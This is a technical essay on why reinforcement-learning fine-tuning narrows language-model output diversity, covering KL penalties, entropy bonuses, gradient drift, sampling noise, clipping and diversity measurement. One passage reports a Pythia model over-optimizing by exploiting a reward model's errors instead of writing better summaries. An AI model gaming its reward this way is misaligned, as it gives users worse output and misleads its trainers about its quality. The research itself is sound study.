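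Replacing the value with 1 in the right-hand column can ruin the policy, even though it looks harmless. The optimal probability of a token is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s′)/β), which at small β is close to π_ref(a|s) times P after that token. Choosing tokens with these probabilities produces the filtered model.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose either of two openings, and finishes correctly 90% of the time from the first and 1% of the time from the second. The optimal odds are then 90 to 1. At β = 0.001 the two values differ by only 0.0045, but the policy depends on that difference divided by β, so the odds are still 90 to 1. If the derivation uses the maximum and sets both values to 1, the odds become even. Taking the maximum therefore doesn't always lower entropy, since here it makes the policy more random than it should be.

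A team can use the same formula to estimate values by sampling from the reference model. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw eight responses per prompt before training, then fit the policy's log-ratios to the reward minus the estimated value. They prove that the optimal policy minimizes their loss if the value is exact. But in their experiments, they calculate the value with β = 0.5 and train the policy with β = 0.001. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, they therefore use a value of 0.717, while the proof requires 0.999.

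The larger β makes the estimate more accurate when successes are rare. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, eight samples contain no success in 92% of cases, which makes the estimate 0. The true value is close to 0 at β = 0.5 but far from it at β = 0.001. The method matched the accuracy of standard algorithms on mathematics while staying closer to the reference model in most comparisons. With two values of β, however, the derivation's exact optimum is no longer the policy that minimizes the loss.

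### When the maximum is a fair approximation

A common defence of simpler methods is that a fine-tuned model has few plausible choices for each token. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) examined a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning on conversations and before reinforcement learning. After the first token, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000.

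They used this to argue that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, addresses a problem that fine-tuned models don't have. PPO reduces noise in its updates but adds some bias, and it clips large updates. In their experiments, accepting the noise worked best, and clipping affected under 5% of the loss per batch. A simpler algorithm beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They also recommend treating the whole response as one action, which has the same exact optimum as treating each token as an action.

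These results support a simpler algorithm for fine-tuned models. The probabilities describe the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the best policy is nearly deterministic. That model's entropy also isn't low over a whole response. A distribution's entropy is at least −ln of its highest probability, so an average of 60% on the top token implies at least 0.51 nats per token. A 100-token response then has at least 51 nats, which is worth at least 5.1 units of reward at β = 0.1, the value Ahmadian and colleagues used on these conversations.

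Later work confirms that probability is concentrated and shows that alignment training concentrates it further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by their branching factor, the effective number of possible next tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines the branching factor as the exponential of the entropy per token and finds that alignment typically reduces it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

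The remaining entropy is uneven across tokens. The review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that tokens used to plan or change direction have higher entropy than those used to carry out a step. A maximum may therefore be accurate for most tokens in a proof but wrong for the few that determine which method the proof uses.

The maximum is a reasonable estimate of a value when β times the entropy of the rest of the response is small compared with the reward differences that matter. To describe a policy, the best token's Q must exceed each competing token's by several times β, and by more if there are many competing tokens. Both conditions should hold when a model has worked out 17 times 23 and only has to write 391, but probably neither holds at the start of a poem.

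### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards uniform text, while a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model. Papers on soft reinforcement learning often treat the two as versions of the same thing, and their mathematics is nearly identical. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, as the case in which the reference is uniform. For a language model, a uniform reference makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, so text drawn from it is gibberish.

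This pull can be strong. Suppose that only 50 of 32,000 tokens are good at each of the 20 branching points, and that one bad choice reduces the reward from 1 to 0. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives a correct response about once in 10^47 attempts, because wrong responses vastly outnumber right ones. β must be below 0.008 for the policy to be right half the time. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05 and a reference model that is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is almost always right.

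*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proves a more general result. It bounds how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best expected reward. Part of that bound is the bonus weight times

$$H \ln |\mathcal{A}| - \ln N^*$$

where H is the response length, |𝒜| is the vocabulary size and N* is the number of optimal responses. An upper bound doesn't prove that the harm occurs, but a simulation with 100,000 actions points the same way. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and didn't help when five or fewer were.

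*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect in a language model. Before reinforcement learning, meaningful tokens held most of the probability at the first position. After training with a plain entropy bonus, the distribution was nearly uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. *TRE* (2026) adds that the risk grows with response length. If 0.1% of the probability at each token goes to invalid choices, a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance of containing at least one. This matters most when a single error spoils everything after it, as is often the case in reasoning.

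Training with an entropy bonus may not be soft reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues note that the entropy term in PPO's loss acts only on the current step. It encourages uncertainty about the next token, but doesn't encourage choosing a token that leaves many good continuations open. The value function then contains no future entropy, so the soft Bellman equation doesn't describe the optimum. A reader can find out which kind of training was used by checking whether the code adds entropy to the return or only to the loss.

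### SimPO as maximum-entropy learning

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) trains on preference pairs as DPO does, but without a reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this reward from an objective that adds an entropy bonus of weight α to the expected reward. As in the DPO derivation, solving the expression for the optimal policy π for the reward gives α ln π plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The paper then sets α = β/|y|, where |y| is the response's length in tokens.

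That last substitution has a gap. The constant is α ln Z, so it no longer cancels when α differs between a long response and a short one. Putting the length-dependent weight into the objective from the start repairs the argument:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \ln \pi(y) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} + \Lambda$$

Λ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it does cancel. The only difference from SimPO's reward is the extra term β/|y|. Between responses of 100 and 200 tokens, this term changes the reward gap by 0.005β, so the link to maximum-entropy learning still holds. SimPO also requires the preferred response to win by a margin, which the entropy bonus doesn't explain.

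Çağatan and Akgün next tested the same objective online, where the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained two small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized at every bonus weight when trained at a learning rate that works well for KL-penalized training, exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better summaries. A learning rate ten times lower gave good results, but so did training with no bonus, which won about 50% of comparisons.

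The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. No run with an entropy bonus beat the starting model, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty. Policies drifted steadily away from the reference model, and much tighter clipping didn't prevent over-optimization.

Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimized and fell in the stable ones, and Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes the exploitation worse. The correlation alone can't establish this, since drifting into strange text may itself raise a policy's entropy. Their entropy penalty prevented over-optimization in the smaller model, which supports their view, but it was unstable in the larger one. The evidence is clearer that an entropy bonus doesn't replace the reference model when the reward is flawed. SimPO may avoid the problem offline because it compares only responses already in the dataset and uses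 a fixed target margin between them.

*Soft Policy Optimization* keeps the reference model and seeks a policy that combines high return with high entropy. It uses the KL-regularized optimum as its target and can learn from responses that the current policy didn't generate. On programming problems, it beat PPO on pass@10 but did worse on pass@1. One would expect this trade-off from a more varied policy, which covers more approaches but puts less probability on the best one. Because the method also changes which responses the model can learn from, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

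## Finding out why training narrows a policy beyond its target

A trained policy can be much narrower than the target distribution of its objective. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the answers 1 and 2, nearly every run ended with only one number, although the target kept the base model's odds between them. The model may be unable to represent the target, or the update rule may favor the more likely of two equally good answers. Sampling noise, clipping and number formats can also narrow a policy. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before changing the objective.

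### When the model can't represent the target

Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. A response consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible responses. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The reference model gives a valid response about 35% of the time, and the filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats per response.

The trained policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, where the last token must match the first. Dymetman trained this policy on the standard objective with exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise. Its entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to the values below.

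| β | Entropy (nats per response) | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.01 the target is almost identical to the filtered model, so it still has about 2.0 nats of entropy. A collapsed target therefore can't explain the loss of diversity here. It may in other cases, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is often already collapsed when a model loses diversity.

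Narrow policies score higher in this example because the objective weights validity far more heavily than closeness to the reference model. The difference between two policies' scores is their difference in validity minus β times their difference in KL divergence. At β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of validity offsets one extra nat of KL divergence. Dymetman compares two policies for a prompt with three valid answers. One is close to the filtered model and valid 93% of the time. The other is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. The second policy scores higher when β is below 0.064.

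Dymetman also shows that the handicapped family contains policies much closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy is. The forward KL from the filtered model is about 6.3 for the collapsed policy and 1.0 for the policy in the family that minimizes it. That policy covers the valid answers better, but only 39% of its responses are valid, which few users would accept.

The handicap also doesn't explain the whole collapse. A policy can be valid every time only if the middle token determines the first, which leaves at most three responses and an entropy of at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The handicap can therefore explain a fall from nine responses to three, but not from three to one. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions is just as valid as one that always answers 000 and is closer to the reference model, so it scores higher at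 every β. The figures Dymetman reports imply that it scores at least 0.003 higher than the trained policy at β = 0.01. Gradient ascent had therefore stopped at a policy that was not the best in its family.

Dymetman also removed the handicap, so that the policy could represent the filtered model. Training from the reference model still collapsed at small β, but starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on what the model can represent.

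Real language models are far more flexible than this policy, but they have a similar limitation. To reproduce the filtered model, a language model would have to compute, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard language model can match the filtered model.

Suppose a reference model uses two methods equally often, and method A gives a correct answer 90% of the time and method B 80%. The filtered model removes the failures and uses the methods in a ratio of 53 to 47. But if a policy can choose a method and can't avoid the errors within it, the average reward for method A is 0.1 higher. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy then favors method A by odds of 22,000 to 1. Huang, Xu and Li prove the general result that if each strategy has a fixed average reward, a large enough gap relative to β makes the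 optimal policy concentrate on the best strategy, even with a KL penalty.

### How an update favors the likelier of two equal answers

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes such cases with gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. If each answer has its own logit z, maximizing expected reward changes it at the rate

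$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where J is the average reward, here the accuracy. The bracket is the answer's advantage, which is 0.5 for both correct answers. But the gradient multiplies it by the answer's probability, so the logits rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The likelier answer pulls ahead although both earn the same reward.

To see how far this goes, consider the quantity exp(−z) for a correct answer. Its rate of change is

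$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_i} = -e^{-z_i}\,p_i\,(1-J) = -\frac{1-J}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both correct answers, so the difference between their values of exp(−z) never changes. The sum of all the logits also stays constant. These two facts determine the split between the correct answers at any accuracy. The table adds two other starting accuracies with the same initial 60:40 split.

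| Starting accuracy | Split at 99% accuracy | Split at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97:3 | 99:1 |
| 50% | 83:17 | 93:7 |
| 90% | 70:30 | 83:17 |

The narrowing is worst on prompts the model rarely solved before training, because those prompts require the largest change in the logits. It also continues after accuracy has almost stopped improving. When training starts from 50% accuracy, for example, the rarer answer loses more than half of its share as accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%.

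In this example, the odds between the two correct answers grow more slowly than the exponential rate the paper claims, which it says holds even when rewards are equal. As accuracy approaches 100%, the advantage of both correct answers approaches zero, so the drift slows. The rarer answer's share eventually falls only in proportion to one over the square root of training time. The paper correctly concludes that one answer wins in the limit under this kind of update, but a real run may stop long before then.

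The drift comes from how training optimizes expected reward, not from that objective alone. A natural gradient optimizes the same objective, but it measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than logits. This removes the factor p from the update, so each logit changes at the rate r − J. Both correct logits then rise equally, and the split stays at 60:40 while accuracy improves.

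Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion by treating each ideal training step as reward maximization with a forward-KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. Such a step preserves the odds between responses with equal rewards, as a forward-KL penalty to the reference model does.

### Whether a KL penalty makes a difference

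The collapse paper states that its equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes that objective. The penalty in effect adds −β ln(p/π_ref) to each answer's reward, which gives the rarer answer a larger reward once its share has fallen. With this term, gradient flow can stop only at the target distribution, where the split is 60:40 again.

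The penalty may act too slowly to matter in practice. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty has no effect and the log-odds between the two correct answers drift at a rate of 0.05. If the split has reached 90:10 and almost all responses are correct, the penalty at β = 0.01 pulls the log-odds back at a rate of only about 0.003. A run that ends at this point looks collapsed, although it would eventually return to 60:40 if training continued. This may also partly explain the collapse in Dymetman's example without the handicap.

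The paper's evidence from training includes a grid task in which four regions earn the same high reward. A policy trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) put most of its probability on one of them, despite an entropy term meant to encourage exploration. This supports the claim that training can favor one of several equally good outcomes. The result doesn't isolate gradient drift as the cause, because the runs also had sampling noise and the four regions are at different distances from the starting square.

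In their post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute the narrowing to a different part of the update. In their toy example, a model completes a sentence with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. Training compares each reward with a running estimate of the average, then resets that estimate to the latest reward. Whenever the model switches from "party" back to "wedding", the reward exceeds the estimate, so the logit for "wedding" keeps increasing without limit.

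A perfect running estimate wouldn't prevent the collapse, because "wedding" would still earn more than the average for as long as "party" had any probability. A commenter had blamed the estimate rather than the update equation. Without a penalty term, always choosing "wedding" is the exact optimum, so the target itself is narrow and the collapse doesn't go beyond it. If both words earned 1, the probability of the first one sampled would rise from 50% to 73%, and the updates would then stop. Turner has since written that evidence made him think reinforcement learning from human feedback is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

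### How sampling noise accumulates

Gradient drift always favors the answer that is already more likely, so it can't explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number that was less likely under the base model. Chance can explain those runs, because real training estimates each gradient from a limited number of samples.

Huang, Yan and colleagues isolate this effect with iterative self-distillation. At each step, the model generates responses and then trains on them as if all were correct. The responses contain no new information, and the average update is exactly zero. But an individual update isn't zero, because any batch contains some responses more often than the model's probabilities predict. The next batch comes from the changed model, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

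Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, and an update moves the gap between their logits up or down by 1 with equal chance. The split becomes 73:27 or 27:73. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 nats either way.

The theorem generalizes this example. If entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along every possible update, the expected entropy after the update can't be higher than the entropy before it. It is strictly lower if the updates are noisy and the function is strictly concave. The theorem concerns the average over possible updates, so a single update can still raise entropy.

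The theorem applies only where entropy is concave. With two answers separated by one logit gap, this holds only while the likelier answer has less than about 82% of the probability. Starting from 90:10, moving the gap up or down by 1 raises the average entropy from 0.33 to 0.35 nats. The theorem therefore describes how a varied policy begins to narrow, but it doesn't prove that expected entropy falls at every later step. A long run can still drift to one extreme and stay there for a long time, because samples of the other answer become rare.

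Huang, Yan and colleagues tested the variance explanation by reversing the reward. A common explanation of entropy loss is that training samples likely responses more often and so reinforces them more often. If that is right, entropy should rise when every response earns −1 instead of 1, because training then pushes likely responses down more often. Under the variance explanation, entropy should still fall on average, because the updates still have a mean of zero and the same variance.

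Both versions were run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, with school mathematics problems. Entropy trended downward in both. With the reversed reward, many steps raised entropy slightly, but occasional large drops more than cancelled the gains. This is good evidence that self-reinforcement isn't necessary for entropy to fall. However, the experiments used one random seed, and the theorem is about averages over many runs.

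The effect is harder to isolate in ordinary reinforcement learning because the average update isn't zero. The most relevant experiment compares training with and without a baseline, an estimate of the average reward that is subtracted from each reward. A suitable baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. Runs with baselines lost entropy more slowly but ended with similar reward on the training problems. This result fits the variance explanation and suggests that larger batches should also slow the loss of entropy.

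The theory makes a prediction that a team could easily check. Noise leaves the average probability of each answer roughly unchanged, so if noise alone drives every run to a single answer, the share of runs that end on an answer should roughly equal its starting probability. For example, if the base model answers 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest, about 20% of runs should end on 2. If gradient drift dominates, nearly all runs should end on 1.

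### The covariance law for next-token entropy

Whether an update raises or lowers the entropy of the next token depends on which tokens it rewards. Raising the probability of a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution, while raising an unlikely one flattens it. Lowering a token's probability has the opposite effects. For a table of logits and a small step of size α, the change in entropy is

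$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha \sum_a \pi(a)^2\,A(a)\,\big[\ln \pi(a) + H\big]$$

where A(a) is the token's advantage. The square bracket is positive for tokens whose log-probability is above average. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. With a natural gradient, π(a)² becomes π(a), and the sum is exactly the covariance between advantage and log-probability.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) credit Cui and colleagues (2025) with a similar result for such a table and derive a more general version for neural networks. In a network, an update to one token also affects others, so the general version includes the overlap between their gradients. To recover the simple formula, Petrenko and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens don't overlap. This can only be approximately true for a softmax,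 because its gradients always average to zero.

The law explains why entropy usually falls when training starts from a good model. Such a model already gives higher probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so advantage and log-probability are positively correlated. This applies even if every update uses fresh samples, but reusing each batch for several updates makes the effect larger. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO reused its batches and lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while an algorithm that used each batch once lost considerably less.

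The law also shows that rising entropy doesn't guarantee that training preserves good answers. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the most likely answer is wrong. Training lowers its probability, so total entropy rises at first, but the split between the two correct answers is already moving away from 60:40.

### How penalizing an unlikely token squeezes the others

Training also lowers the probability of bad responses, and this can narrow a policy by making its most likely responses even more likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and an update with a step size of 1 penalizes the least likely one. The gradient lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. The new probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains 8 percentage points. Less than 1 point of that comes from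 the penalized token, and the rest comes from the two middle tokens, which the update didn't penalize.

Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect. It doesn't occur when the update penalizes the most likely token, whose probability in this example would fall from 60% to 44%, flattening the distribution. Squeezing is therefore a particular risk for methods such as direct preference optimization, which keep lowering the probability of rejected responses that may already be very unlikely under the policy. A model that generates its own training responses seldom samples very unlikely tokens.

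The effect may also explain the pattern in the reversed-reward test. Most tokens sampled there are likely ones, and penalizing them raises entropy a little. Penalizing the occasional unlikely token shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, which lowers entropy by a larger amount.

### Clipping and number formats

Many algorithms compare a token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the response. If the ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if all the ratios stay in this range, a single round of updates can't change next-token entropy by more than 20%.

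This bound doesn't prevent collapse, since ten rounds that each remove 20% of the remaining entropy would together remove 89% of it. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in range, because it acts only on sampled tokens, and updates on those tokens can change the network's other probabilities.

The upper limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach 1.2 times that value, but a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. Raising only the upper limit therefore lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow more. DAPO does this with a range of 0.8 to 1.28, and it kept more entropy than GRPO in the experiments. On the larger of the two models, however, its entropy sometimes rose uncontrollably.

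Rounding can work against this design. Common training software converts log-probabilities to bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format, before calculating the ratio. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average. They also found that, with rounding, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. Both changes make it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability.

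The average bias seems too small to explain a collapse by itself. For log-probabilities between −8 and −16, neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, which gives an average bias of at most about 0.05%. Errors in individual ratios can be over 100 times larger, so they may matter more.

Whatever the exact mechanism, numerical precision had a large effect on entropy. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO to complete tasks in simulated apps, and its entropy collapsed. When they calculated the ratios in full precision and trained in float16, another 16-bit format with finer precision, entropy rose instead. They report this reversal for both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It does show that a team should check its number formats before blaming an objective for low entropy.

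### Telling useful convergence from collapse

A fall in entropy can be a sign of success. Huang, Yan and colleagues split a policy's entropy over whole responses into parts:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here ρ is accuracy, H⁺ is the entropy among correct responses, and H⁻ is the entropy among incorrect ones. h(ρ) is the entropy of whether a response is correct, which is at most 0.69 nats. In the experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones. Replacing incorrect responses with correct ones therefore lowers a model's entropy even if the correct responses stay just as varied.

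For example, suppose H⁺ is 100 nats and H⁻ is 300. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and neither value changes, total entropy falls from about 201 to 120 nats. Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the roughly linear relation between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found in training runs. That relation alone can't show that a model has lost useful variety. H⁺ is a better curve to watch because it falls only if correct responses become less varied.

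In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. They used a simpler rule, diagnosing collapse only when entropy kept falling and reward had stopped improving. They then returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued training with more encouragement to explore. Validation scores improved after one such restart, but the agent's tool budget was also growing, so the restart may not have caused the improvement.

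This rule can detect a run that has stopped learning too early, but it can also flag a model that has fully mastered a task with one right answer, because that model has low entropy and flat reward too. The rule would miss the narrowing in the gradient-flow example, where the distribution over correct answers narrows while accuracy is still rising.

Petrenko and colleagues give evidence that entropy throughout training matters more than entropy at the end. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher test accuracy, especially on the simulated apps, while runs whose entropy differed only near the end performed about equally well. When they trained models on one task and then another, the models trained with GRPO lost most of their entropy on the first task and did poorly on the second, while models that had kept their entropy continued to learn. Losing entropy can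 therefore cause harm that doesn't appear until a team trains the model further.

Once a team has found that correct responses are narrowing, it still needs to identify the cause. The mechanisms above suggest the following tests.

| Suspected cause | What to test |
|---|---|
| The target is already narrow | Calculate the target's odds from the reference probabilities, the rewards and β |
| The model can't represent the target | Fine-tune the model on valid responses from the reference model, and see whether it becomes both accurate and varied |
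| Updates favor likelier answers | Repeat the run with other seeds, and see whether it settles on the answers that the reference model favored |
| Sampling noise accumulates | See whether different seeds settle on different answers, and whether larger batches slow the narrowing |
| Clipping or rounding distorts updates | Calculate the ratios in full precision, then change the clipping limits |

### Late accuracy failures and a warning index

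Narrowing may eventually harm accuracy as well. Huang, Xu and Li saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training under five recipes, and they attribute the drops to a loss of reasoning strategies. They use gradients to define a strategy. Two responses share a strategy if an update that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if both react similarly to updates from other responses. This definition roughly matches what people would call a method, because solutions to mathematics problems had much more strongly aligned gradients when they used the same method than when they used different ones.

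Their explanation combines two theorems. One proves that, for any given prompt, training is very likely to concentrate nearly all the probability on a single strategy. It depends on these conditions:

- Training uses GRPO, DAPO or a related algorithm called GSPO, without a KL penalty, and updates the comparison policy at every step.
- Accuracy stays above 0% and below 100% for about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.
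- The response length in tokens is much greater than 1 and much smaller than 1/η, while its cube is much greater than 1/η.

With a learning rate of one in a million, responses of 1,000 tokens meet the last condition, but responses of 100 tokens don't, because 100³ is exactly one million. The theorem doesn't put a number on "much greater", so we can't use it to predict the step at which a particular run will narrow.

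Under the other theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. For N test questions with at least m strategies each at the start, the minimum grows roughly as m times N to the power of the accuracy. The theorem assumes that strategies for one question rarely produce the correct answer to another. Huang, Xu and Li conclude that training keeps removing strategies until the model has fewer than the minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

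That conclusion is less secure than the observed drops. The minimum includes an unspecified constant. If this constant is 1, a model with 75% accuracy on 500 questions and four initial strategies per question needs about 423 strategies. A model that keeps only one strategy per question still has 500, which is above the minimum, provided that each question's strategies count separately. The paper also argues that removing all but one strategy removes more entropy than training can lose without failing. But a policy that always gives one correct solution to each question has 100% accuracy, so narrowing alone doesn't make failure inevitable. Losing the other strategies may matter because the remaining one works poorly on new problems.

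Huang, Xu and Li also offer a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For a group of G responses to a prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}$$

where vᵢ is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. It needs no extra training or labels. Huang, Xu and Li measured it on two models before reinforcement learning, using three datasets, and set an alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal.

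In these runs, the index crossed this threshold before accuracy collapsed. With GRPO, it crossed early in training but surged only shortly before the collapse. The threshold is very sensitive. For 16 responses with gradients of equal size, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average pairwise similarity below 0.001, where identical gradients score 1. An early crossing therefore shows that the responses' gradients have begun to align, but not how soon accuracy will fall.

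Accuracy didn't collapse in the same way on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Huang, Xu and Li explain that with so few possible answers, a strategy for one question often gives the correct option for another, which violates an assumption of their second theorem. On multiple-choice tasks, a model can therefore lose most of its strategies without a sudden drop in accuracy to reveal it.

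## Measuring whether a trained model has lost diversity

A model can lose most of its diversity while its accuracy keeps rising, so a team has to measure diversity separately. The team chooses a fixed set of prompts, samples many responses from the model before and after each training stage, discards the bad ones, and counts how many different answers remain. The choices made at each step can change the result.

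### Taking the measurement

Each type of task needs its own prompts and a separate result. A narrower range of answers is desirable in arithmetic but a loss in poetry, so an average over both means little. Adding prompts also helps more than adding samples per prompt. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) simulated tests of whether a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. With about a million responses in total, the chance of detecting the loss was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 responses per problem from each model, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 responses per problem from each model.

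Sampling settings can hide variety that the model has. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to p. If a model's first token is "Io" with probability 92%, a top-p of 0.9 makes it answer Io every time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 turns an 80:20 split between two tokens into 91:9. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although the recommended temperature for its base model is 1.0. Sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off measures the policy itself, and repeating the measurement at the finished product's settings shows what users will see.

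The next step is to discard wrong or incoherent responses, which would otherwise count as variety. This usually leaves a different number of responses from each model. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model solved a typical school mathematics problem in about 8.5 of 16 attempts, and the trained models in about 15. A larger sample tends to contain more distinct answers, so a fair comparison draws the same number of good responses from each model.

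For open-ended prompts, the filter is usually a reward model or a language model judge. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that both kinds of automatic score agreed less with people when responses were of similar quality. A strict cut-off could therefore remove good but unusual answers, so it is safer to remove only clear failures.

Grouping the remaining responses by meaning requires a rule for what counts as a different answer, and embeddings of whole responses are a weak substitute. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people judge how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning. The similarity of whole-response embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with these judgments, while matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model reached 0.61.

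The rule also has to cover responses that list several answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. They reported the effective number of comparisons, which is the exponential of the entropy and equals n when n answers are equally common. This number was 6.2 over all comparisons but 1.9 among responses that gave a single metaphor. Much of the apparent variety came from 132 responses that listed several metaphors.

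Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoints shows which training stage reduced its variety. The change from the base model to supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to measure, because a base model has not learned to answer questions in a fixed format. In Yang's tests, one small base model hit the length limit on 78% of its responses. Qiu and colleagues had to show their base models three examples in the prompt, so they used those models only as a rough reference and compared the later checkpoints with one another.

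### What each measure misses

Suppose people ask two models which car to buy, and each model replies in 40 tokens. One model always recommends the same car, but at ten places it chooses with equal probability among four interchangeable words, such as "reliable" and "dependable". The other model recommends one of four cars with equal probability and always uses the same wording.

| Measure | One car, many wordings | Four cars, one wording |
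|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token (nats) | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Entropy per response (nats) | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| Possible responses | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| Different cars | 1 | 4 |
| Entropy over cars (nats) | 0 | 1.39 |
| Pass@k if all four cars count as correct | 100% | 100% |

Token entropy is ten times higher for the model that always gives the same answer. Real models show similar mismatches between token entropy and diversity. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token entropy couldn't distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version with a diversity reward, even though the diversity reward led to more kinds of route through a graph. On science questions, self-distillation had higher token entropy than GRPO but lower pass@16.

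Counting different word sequences can mislead in the same way. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from a base model with stories from its reasoning version. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Entropy per response has the same weakness as token entropy, and it also grows with length. Averaging −ln π(y|x) over sampled responses is an easy way to estimate it without bias, provided the probabilities come from the same settings as the samples.

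A count of distinct meanings ignores how common each one is. If every answer appears in the samples, the count is the same for four equally common answers as for one at 97% and three at 1% each. An answer with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 samples, so the count also depends on the number of samples. Reporting the share of the most common answer alongside the count shows whether one answer dominates, and using the same number of samples for every model keeps the counts comparable.

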